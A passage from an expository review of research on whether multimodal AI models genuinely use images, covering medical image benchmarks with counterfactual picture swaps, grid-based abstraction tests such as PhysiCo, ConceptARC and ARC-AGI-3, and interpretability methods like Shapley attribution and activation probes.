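With the pictures, accuracy rose sharply. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on vision once the text clues were weaker. The new wrong options may also have been easier to reject, since journal editors choose look-alike diseases for the original ones. GPT-5's visual gain was 71 points, compared with 29 on the original questions, and a model that ignored the pictures could not have achieved that. Even so, this improvement lowers the study's overall robustness score.

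The last manipulation, which worked like a minimal pair, replaced the picture with one of another disease from the answer options, so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

Gu and colleagues attribute the drops in score to memorised links between pictures and answers. But a program that always repeated the original answer would score zero on the new pictures, and random guessing would score 20%. The models evidently used many of the new pictures, though less well than the originals.

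The new pictures came from a web search and were checked by hand, and some may have been harder to interpret than a journal's chosen example. In one question, the original answer was Chiari malformation, a defect at the base of the skull. When the new picture showed a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered Paget disease, a mistake that can't come from remembering the original answer.

Answer options give models clues that are absent when they have to write a report. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM questions but did slightly worse at writing chest X-ray reports. On a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the radiologist's findings, GPT-5 scored 0.140, GPT-4o 0.153 and MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, 0.273.

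Eric Topol (2026) announced the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* that June and concluded that the models were not ready. Developers had released stronger models by then, and the study's results support the narrower conclusion that the tested models did interpret pictures, but less well than their quiz scores implied.

### Physicians grade the reasons

Gu and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. They found correct answers justified with features that were not in the image, early misreadings that later steps reinforced, and orderly descriptions that did not lead to the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on the NEJM questions and on VQA-RAD for every model except o4-mini.

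In an earlier study, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (2024), Jin, Chen and colleagues counted faulty reasons in GPT-4V's responses to 207 NEJM questions. GPT-4V was an early version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures. They prompted it to describe the picture, then give relevant medical knowledge, then reason and answer. Nine physicians graded each part separately, using the journal's explanation as a guide.

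GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly and physicians working without reference material answered 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians who could look things up reached 95.2%. The physicians found at least one flaw in 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers, or about 60 of 169. The description of the picture was faulty in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

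Some flaws mattered more than others. For example, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed one case of syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. The grades are uncertain because only one physician graded each question. When other physicians regraded 34 questions, agreement about the picture descriptions was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so weaker graders may have missed some. Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' own reasons, so there is no human rate of flawed reasoning to compare with GPT-4V's.

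*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* has since tested newer models on Japan's radiology board examination, with and without the images. Radiologists rated the legitimacy of each response separately from its accuracy. The same group had earlier found that giving GPT-4 Turbo the images did not improve its accuracy and significantly lowered the radiologists' ratings of its responses.

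Newer models did better on both measures. Images significantly improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. Radiologists also rated the responses of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as more legitimate than those of GPT-4 Turbo. But o3, the most accurate model, scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images, so a radiologist could judge many of its explanations sound even if the model made little use of the scan.

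Asking about unusual anatomy makes it easier to check whether a model's reason matches the picture. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) uses real scans as natural counterfactuals. A model states whether anything in a scan is atypical and explains why, and GPT-5 then checks the explanation against the known abnormality. If a scan shows a single kidney and the model reports a fracture, its "yes" is correct but its explanation fails. GPT-5 receives the name of the abnormality but not the scan, so it may miss invented details that accompany the right finding.

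### What a written reason can show

A model with medical knowledge can write a convincing description of a picture from the diagnosis alone. For example, dermatomyositis often causes a purple rash on the eyelids, so a model that has guessed "dermatomyositis" can describe the rash without using the photograph.

Such a description is weak evidence that the model used the photograph. Suppose a model that uses the photograph mentions the rash 95% of the time, and one that starts by guessing the diagnosis mentions it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so by Bayes' rule the mention barely changes the odds that the model used the photograph. A correctly described scar above the left eyebrow would be much stronger evidence. If the first model mentions it 40% of the time and the second 1%, the ratio is 40. The best evidence comes from details that neither the question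 nor the diagnosis makes likely.

Experimenters can also keep the picture and change the patient's story. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies AI training data, did this with a photograph of a skin lesion. When the story changed, four of six models reversed their reading and reported that the photograph showed the puncture mark of an insect bite but not the bull's-eye pattern associated with Lyme disease. A doctor would also let the patient's story influence the diagnosis, but the story should not determine whether they see a puncture mark in the photograph.

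*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports a similar reliance on text in two back-pain cases. Models tended to find the main diagnosis, which the patient's history suggested, but made mistakes about a second diagnosis that required the scan. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

A model can judge a medical image correctly and still fail to locate the finding. In *ABRA* (2026), models operated radiology software to mark lesions and to classify breast images on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 on both tasks when the benchmark supplied the findings, but when it had to find them itself, it scored 0.64 on classification and 0.02 on marking. None of the ten models scored above 0.25 on marking without supplied findings. Exact marking is demanding, and a model might notice a lesion without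 giving its position accurately. Still, a user who relied on the classification score of 0.64 would overestimate the model's ability to point to the lesion that justifies its rating.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing the reasoning. If they change "left lung" to "right lung" and the answer about the affected side stays the same, the answer did not depend on that step. If the answer changes, the model may only have followed the text it was given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) identifies this as a major problem for such tests on medical models and adds controls for it. Even a successful test shows only that the answer depends on the reasoning, which could still have come from the patient's history rather than the scan.

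*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy on medical images compared with answering directly. The paper suggests that the reasoning builds on early misreadings instead of correcting them. If so, the written steps influence the answer even when they describe the image wrongly.

### Private and recent images

Journal quizzes are public, so a model may have seen them in training, and other benchmarks can have the same weakness. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study with 298 radiology questions, found some of them online almost word for word. Testing with privately held images removes most of this risk.

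*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) introduced 50 difficult cases, on which radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. GPT-5's 81% on the NEJM questions was evidently a poor predictor of its performance on hard scans. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* soon reported that the new model had overtaken the trainees. It was tested on the same private cases, with the same prompt and grading rules, so memory of a published quiz can't easily explain the improvement.

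RadLE 2.0, the 2026 version, has 200 cases. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists' accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But the main score also depends on confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. On this measure, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. The remaining gap therefore reflects overconfidence as well as errors in reading the scans.

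Two other studies used different safeguards and found strong results. Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy*, gave four models 208 questions from a medical school's examinations, with the contextual information removed. ChatGPT-5.1 answered 75.5% correctly. Without patient histories, it must have relied on the images for many of these answers, though the answer options may have helped on some questions.

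The other study used 95 cases from the Radiological Society of North America's 2024 meeting. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports that OpenAI's o1 got 59% right, comparable to expert radiologists. OpenAI released o1 at about the time of the meeting, so the model's training data probably didn't include the answers.

Progress has varied by type of image. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at using images to refine a conclusion. GPT-5 improved considerably on mammograms but was only moderately accurate on brain tumours and tissue slides. The paper concluded that the model was not quite ready for independent clinical use.

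Testing on unseen cases rules out memorised answers, but not reliance on cues such as a chest drain, which appear in images from every hospital. These studies also differ from clinical practice, where a radiologist can compare earlier scans and most patients don't have the kind of disease chosen for quizzes. The Decoder describes two medical agents, MIRA and AMIE, that performed about as well as general practitioners, but the consultations were simulated.

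## The same concept tested in words and in pictures

A new X-ray tests whether a model can apply its knowledge to a new case in a familiar format. Experimenters can also keep the concept the same and change the format. Someone who understands gravity can recognise it in a written definition, a photograph of a falling apple or a crude drawing. A model that has only learned which words go with "gravity" should recognise the definition and fail on the drawing. If a model does better in one format than in another, that suggests its success depends on the format.

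A gap could also have other causes. The model may know the concept but misread the drawing, so the experimenter has to check what the model can recognize in it. The task may also be harder in one format, since choosing among four answers is easier than reproducing a picture exactly.

### Physical concepts drawn on grids

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (Yu et al., 2025) used this design to test whether language models are stochastic parrots. Its benchmark, PhysiCo, mainly covers 52 high-school physics concepts. In the verbal part, a model reads a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name and other giveaways masked (such as "Isaac Newton" for gravity) and picks the concept from four options. GPT-3.5 got 97.3% of these right and GPT-4 got 95.0%.

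In the other part, the model receives three pairs of coloured grids, each showing a scene before and after a change, and picks the concept that explains the changes. One pair for gravity depicts an apple falling from a tree. Harder pairs depict a parabola or gravity weakening with distance. Annotators drew the pairs in the "core" set. The "associative" set comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Annotators chose the puzzles that reminded them of a physical concept.

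Models received the grids either as text, with a number for each colour, or as images. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Who or what answers | Core, development set | Core, test set | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, grids as text | 41.3% | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o, grids as text | 34.0% | 31.3% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, grids as text | 41.5% | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| o3-mini, grids as text | 46.0% | 46.5% | 42.5% |
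| GPT-4o, grids as images | 52.3% | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o1, grids as images | 53.0% | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| People | 92.0% | 89.5% | 77.8% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are stochastic parrots about these concepts, because they can recall and describe them but not recognise them in abstract form. However, GPT-4V and GPT-4o were also almost perfect at recognising the concepts in photographs from a Google image search, so their knowledge was not confined to words. Photographs of gravity or buoyancy may show stock examples, which a model could recognise much as it recognises a cow by the grass. The gap in PhysiCo is between familiar and abstract presentations, not between words and pictures. GPT-4o even did better on the core grids when they came as images.

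### Parroting or poor perception

To check whether GPT-4o could read the grids, Yu and colleagues asked it to describe the objects in 60 pairs and say what had changed. Annotators judged 86.7% of its answers correct. Since each item has three pairs, GPT-4o would read all three correctly in 0.867³, or 65%, of items if its errors were independent. A model that named the concept whenever it read all three pairs correctly, and otherwise guessed, would score

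0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.74

GPT-4o scored 52.3% and 45.2% on the two core sets. Misreading can therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-4o and people, but probably not most of it, especially since a model that misreads one pair may still be able to identify the concept.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the format more familiar. Giving GPT-4 three solved examples about other concepts left its score on the core development set about the same, and nine examples lowered it from 41.3% to 32.8%. Training two small open models, Mistral and Llama 3, on large numbers of grids did not help either. Both models scored about 25% before and after training, so this is weak evidence about models that could already do some of the task.

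Given these controls, the unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the controls don't show that the models were merely parroting when they answered questions about definitions correctly. Recognising inertia in a few moving squares requires an analogy as well as knowledge of inertia, and people sometimes disagree about such analogies. In a sample of the associative items, people thought in 10.4% of cases that none of the four options fitted. The results support the narrower conclusion that these models had learned the concepts in a form they could not easily transfer to abstract drawings.

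DeepSeek-R1 got the best associative score of any model but one of the lower scores on the core test set, because it worked out an exact rule for turning the first grid into the second. This strategy suits ARC puzzles but not the looser sketches in the core set.

### Checking the rule as well as the answer

A model can also solve a grid puzzle without using the concept the puzzle is meant to test. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) checked for this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid.

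The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of this study and not the Margaret Mitchell of the stochastic parrots paper, had earlier tested GPT-4 on ConceptARC. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that both the text-only and the multimodal versions were far behind people. By 2025 the best models had caught up when the grids came as text. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the output grids exactly right, compared with 73% for people, who worked from pictures. When o3 received pictures, its accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could run Python code to analyse them.

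Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state its rule, and sorted the rules into three classes:

- Intended rules use the concept that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- Unintended rules fit all the examples but use some other pattern.
- Incorrect rules do not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from text, proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong output for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the least frequent numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. Someone looking at a picture could not use this rule, because colours have no numerical order.

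The table compares how often each model produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule. All the models could use Python. The rule figures for text are calculated from the study's percentages for right and wrong grids. For example, o3 stated the intended rule for 72.7% of its right grids and 9.4% of its wrong ones, which works out to 57% of all puzzles.

| Model | Text: right grid / intended rule | Pictures: right grid / intended rule |
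|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% / 57% | 29.2% / 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% / 46% | 5.8% / 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% / 58% | 6.9% / 14.4% |

When the tasks were given as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended abstraction. About 27% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for people, or 9% if rules too unclear to classify are excluded. Accuracy did not overstate Claude's abstraction in the same way, because Claude often stated the intended rule and then produced a wrong or badly formatted grid.

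With pictures, accuracy understated how often all three models found the intended rule. Gemini stated that rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. Many failures came from misjudging the size of the grid, putting an object slightly out of place or confusing colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's picture answers and 77% of Gemini's. For o3, the gap between text and pictures was much smaller in stated rules than in accuracy. It stated the intended rule 57% of the time with text and 40% with pictures, whereas its accuracy alone might suggest that it hardly reasoned abstractly about pictures at all.

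### How far to trust the stated rules

A model may state a rule other than the one it used, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each output grid followed from the stated rule. It did in more than 90% of cases. This makes the rules better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a medical explanation that would fit many different images, though a model could still use one method and describe another that gives the same grid.

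The rules also varied between runs. When the three models solved 48 of the puzzles three times, their rules stayed in the same class for only about 55% of the puzzles, although the overall proportions were stable. So a single unintended rule is weak evidence about how a model generally solves that puzzle.

The comparison with people is also flawed, because people saw pictures while the models that used number patterns had received numbers. People might have used the same shortcuts if they had worked from numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that, even if so, high accuracy on text wouldn't establish humanlike abstraction, which is the inference they dispute. They also stress that an unintended rule isn't a mistake, since a puzzle's examples often permit several rules and only the designers' intentions make one of them right.

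An experimenter can reduce this dependence on intentions by adding test grids on which the rules give different outputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of three. The best of the open models they tested, working from text, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right in less than 24% of the puzzles. In some of the partly solved puzzles, the model may have used a rule that works only for certain grids. In others, it may have had the right rule but applied it imperfectly, since a model that made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

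Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the puzzles. These grouped more by the operation involved, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by concepts such as "inside and outside". The models had apparently formed abstractions that covered many different puzzles, but these abstractions were not the concepts the benchmark's designers had chosen.

Changing the format within text can reveal a dependence on numbers more directly. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in two sets of ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They infer that the model had adapted to the usual digits in training. Odd symbols may also be harder for a language model to process, but there is separate evidence that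 models have been trained on ARC's format. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the next benchmark, reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour for each digit, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or colours. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so most of its success did not depend on the digits.

### Diagrams, graphs and sentences

*CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to diagrams from Wikipedia. The researchers used Gemini to reduce each diagram to a list of facts, each naming two things and the relation between them. The test presents the content as the original diagram, as a plain graph of labelled points and lines, or as sentences. For each diagram, the model answers four multiple-choice questions, which require it to recognise an element, identify a relation, connect the content to wider knowledge and draw a conclusion.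 The table gives the average accuracy of 15 open vision-language models.

| Presentation | Recognition | Relations | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | 80.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| Plain graph | 76.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| Sentences | 89.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.1% |

Chi and colleagues look for three shortcuts, using a separate comparison for each. The first is visual memorisation, in which a model remembers a diagram from training. They expected the plain graphs to be easier to read, so they attribute the models' 2-point advantage on the original diagrams to memory. But missing information in the graphs could easily account for those 2 points. An original diagram can convey information through its layout that the graph lacks, and human reviewers judged the lists of facts incomplete for 14–29% of the diagrams they checked.

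Knowledge recall means answering from general knowledge instead of the diagram. The evidence for it is that, with diagrams, models scored about 5 points lower on recognition, supposedly the simplest task, than on the other three. But recognition was also the hardest task when the content came as sentences, by 2 points on average, so part of the difference comes from the questions. Chi and colleagues also contradict themselves about model size, saying in one place that larger models rely less on this shortcut and in another that they rely on it more.

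The third shortcut is to use clues in the wording of the questions and options. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Chi and colleagues tested for this shortcut by replacing the diagram in the recognition task with a blank image, and estimated its size at about 15%. Like any blind test, this can't show that models ignore the diagrams they receive. Their printed example is weak because a random guess had a one in four chance of being right. Llama 3.2 90B had to name the colour of a television channel in a missing graph and correctly chose teal, reasoning that the colour would be distinct.

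These differences are not enough to support Chi and colleagues' conclusion that the models' performance comes largely from shortcuts. A clearer finding is that the models scored about 8 points lower on the graphs than on the sentences, although both came from the same facts. Having to read content from a picture lowered their accuracy far less than it lowered o3's on ConceptARC, where one misplaced square made the whole answer wrong.

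### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

All these results come from models that newer ones have overtaken. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs. For a completed level it is

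S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100%.

The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Such scores depend heavily on the setup that connects the model to the games.

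ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the organization's two setups, which differ in what the model can remember. The standard setup keeps only the notes a model chooses to write. The other, adapted to the developer's own tools, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one, so the lower score reflects lost memory more than a failure to understand the games.

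GPT-6 Astra's input was almost certainly text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received only a text version of each frame, and Astra's notes refer to colours by number, as a reader of numerical grids would. The benchmark does not require text. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that developers can supply images, symbols or summaries of the objects, and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a setup that supplies every frame as both text and an image. In a competition entry that ARC Prize describes, the open model Gemma 4 31B plays from pictures of the board. Running one model on the same games in each format would show how much the format matters.

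The scores disprove any general claim that language models cannot work out abstract rules in an unfamiliar grid world. Yu and colleagues had blamed the PhysiCo results on intrinsic deficiencies in the models. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, in games that ARC Prize had not made public. The games' designers also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. A model could still solve one level with an unintended rule, but that rule would have to keep working as later levels combined it with new rules.

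Practice on similar games may have helped. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate millions of training puzzles for this kind of benchmark, and its authors believe that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. Success on those has not always carried over to ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize.

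Because the input was text, the scores don't show whether current models would still misread ConceptARC's pictures or fail to recognise gravity in a drawing. Other games provide some evidence of progress with pictures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from images alone, though the game is famous and has many published guides.

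## Evidence from inside the model that the picture was used

A correct answer about a picture rarely shows how the model reached it. Suppose a benchmark has pictures of 90 yellow bananas and 10 green ones. A program that reads the colour from each picture but gets one in ten wrong scores 90%, and so does a program that always answers "yellow". Examining how each program computes its answer would tell them apart.

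Each layer of a neural network produces activations, the vectors of numbers that it passes to the next layer. Researchers who have a copy of the model can read any activation, or change one and let the computation continue. They use these methods, along with simpler changes to the input, to find out how much an answer depends on the picture, what information about the picture the activations contain, and whether that information affects the answer.

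### Dividing the credit between picture and text

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, borrowed a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the tokens of text and the patches of the picture, and the winnings are the model's output, such as the probability of its answer. The credit for part j is

φⱼ = average of [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

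where val(S) is the output when the model receives only the parts in S and the rest are masked. The average covers every order in which the experimenter could add the parts, and S contains the parts added before j. The text share is then

text share = Σ|φ| for the text / Σ|φ| for the text and the picture

Suppose there are only two players, the whole question and the whole picture. A model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.1 with both masked, 0.8 with the question alone, 0.2 with the picture alone and 0.9 with both. The question raises the probability by 0.7 whether it is added first or second, and the picture raises it by 0.1, so the text share is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. With 40 parts there are about a trillion possible subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the credits from a random sample of 81.

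The method covers cases that visual gain misses. If a model counts six legs on a picture of a five-legged dog and answers "four" without the picture, its visual gain is zero because both answers are wrong, even though the picture changed its answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank applied the method to six models on VALSE, a benchmark that pairs true captions with slightly altered ones. The average text share was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and 56–62% for four versions of ALBEF. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), they extended the method to four models that, unlike the first six, write free text. Each has 7 billion parameters. On questions from VQA v2, the text shares of these four were between 85% and 97%.

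A high text share does not mean that the model ignored the picture, so those figures support the stochastic parrot critique less than they seem to. Suppose the banana is green, and the probability of "green" is 0.05 with both inputs masked, 0.1 with the question alone, 0.15 with the picture alone and 0.9 with both. The question's credit is 0.40 and the picture's is 0.45, so the text share is 47%. Yet the picture is the only reason the answer is "green" and not "yellow". The question gets credit because it makes the model name a colour at all, and instructions about the form of the answer can get credit in the same way.

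A model's text share is also a poor guide to its ability. BakLLaVA and mPLUG-Owl3 had similar text shares on VQA v2, at 87% and 85%. But when asked whether captions from VALSE matched their pictures, BakLLaVA rejected every caption, while mPLUG-Owl3 was right 76% of the time.

The text share was 1 to 30 points lower when the models explained an answer than when they gave it. An explanation can therefore draw on the picture more than the answer it is supposed to justify, which is relevant to the written reasons that physicians graded.

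Attribution methods can also disagree about the same model. Gat and colleagues swapped in random pictures and texts and concluded that LXMERT relied more on text. Frank and colleagues removed parts of the input, measured how well the models could predict what was missing, and concluded that the models relied more on vision. Measured with MM-SHAP, LXMERT's text share is 51.5% for VQA v2 questions. For matching pictures with captions from COCO, it is 35.5% when the caption is right and 62.8% when it is wrong. The dispute is partly about which task to measure, since LXMERT's reliance on pictures varies with the task and with whether the caption is right.

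### Reading information from activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the colour of a banana, from a model's activations. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is an activation vector, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

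The best-known precedent in the stochastic parrot debate is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), a study of a language model trained without pictures. The small model, Othello-GPT, was trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It was given neither the rules nor the board, but its top predicted move was legal 99.99% of the time. Probes classified each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found representations of the board in seven language models.

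The second experiment was necessary because a probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answer. A powerful enough classifier could read a banana's colour from the raw pixels, before the model had processed them. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. Linear probes on Othello-GPT had error rates above 20%, and only probes with an extra layer could read the state of the board.

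### Visual information that the model fails to use

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared complete vision-language models with their own image encoders on six tasks that require little outside knowledge. They tested four encoders, each connected to the language model Vicuna. In low-level matching, for example, the task is to find which of four dots on a photograph, labelled A to D, marks the same point as a dot on another photograph of the same scene.

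To test the encoder directly, the researchers compared its vector for the patch under the first dot with its vectors for the patches under the other four, and chose the most similar. This required no training except on the depth task, which needed a trained component. The complete model received the pictures and a multiple-choice question. The table gives the results for the encoder DINOv2. Random guessing would score 25% on the three matching tasks and 50% on depth and art style.

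| Task | Encoder read directly | Complete model | Complete model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Matching parts by function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Which object is closer (depth) | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Finding the different 3D object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

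The complete model did worse than the direct reading for every encoder on every task. To find the cause, Fu and colleagues tried the same direct reading on the picture vectors inside the language model. It still worked, so the information had survived that far. Training a few extra vectors to serve as a better prompt helped only slightly. When they trained one component at a time on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of parameters in each, training the language model usually helped most.

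The comparison favours the encoder, because the experimenters' program was given the locations of the dots and written to compare them. The complete model had to find the dots, read their labels, work out what the question required and name a letter. Fu and colleagues' own results suggest that this was a large part of the difficulty, since training the language model made it attend more to the dots and labels. The models with Vicuna also came from earlier work by Karamcheti and colleagues, in which training had changed only the component connecting Vicuna to each encoder, so Vicuna itself had not been trained to use pictures. But Fu and colleagues found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder for use in the complete model.

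Newer open models still have the problem. *Sophon* (2026) reports that probes on five encoders reached 83–85% on a spatial task, while models built on those encoders scored 35–55%. Further training could close the gap without improving the encoder. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) locates a similar loss more precisely. When models had to match points between real photographs, probes could recover the match from the picture vectors but did worse at the position where the model produces its answer.

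Researchers disagree about how well visual information survives inside the language model. Fu and colleagues found little loss before the final layer, but *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about object outlines built up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped steeply. Some of these models could make better use of the visual information they already have. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026), Liu raised the accuracy of several families of models, without any training, by masking parts of the picture to highlight the regions that their deeper layers already attended to.

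### Mirage Probes

Fu and colleagues looked for information about the picture. *Mirage Probes* instead looks for a sign that a model is answering as it would have done without one, even though it has the picture. It uses questions from VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA and two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rephrases each question four times without changing its meaning.
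2. The model responds to every version, once with the picture and once without.
3. A program labels the response with the picture "mirage-like" if both responses give the same answer in similar words. It labels the response "non-mirage-like" if the model, when it had no picture, said that it could not answer or was unsure. The study discards the remaining cases.
4. Researchers train probes on the model's activations during the response with the picture, using pairs of versions of the same question that received opposite labels.

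The linear probes take as input the vectors passed between the model's layers. Rephrasing the questions keeps the subject and picture the same within each pair, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognising the topic. As a further check, the study trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses alone. The table gives accuracy on held-out responses, where guessing would score 50%.

| Questions | Ovis: linear probe / words only / difference probe | Qwen: linear probe / words only / difference probe |
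|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% / 61.9% / 97.4% | 72.0% / 59.1% / 96.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% / 57.7% / 90.8% | 57.8% / 54.8% / 79.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% / 66.7% / 71.0% | 57.2% / 45.5% / 76.2% |
| All three | 72.2% / 64.9% / 91.8% | 61.2% / 52.2% / 77.4% |

The linear probes beat the word classifier by 1 to 13 points, so the activations contain somewhat more information about the label than the words do. Some datasets are tiny, though. The Ovis probes for MedXpertQA had only 18 training responses. When the study used a larger dataset without matched pairs, the word classifier beat these linear probes on every set of questions.

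The difference probe's much higher scores are harder to interpret. The probe receives the activations with the picture minus those without it. The label depends on whether the responses with and without the picture were alike, and similar responses tend to produce similar activations. The probe may therefore be detecting the similarity that defines the label.

The label is only a behavioural proxy for ignoring the picture. A model that correctly reads the colour of a yellow banana from a photograph would still be labelled mirage-like if it also answered "yellow" without the photograph. The study describes its labels as heuristic and its results as correlational, since it did not change any activations to see whether the answers changed.

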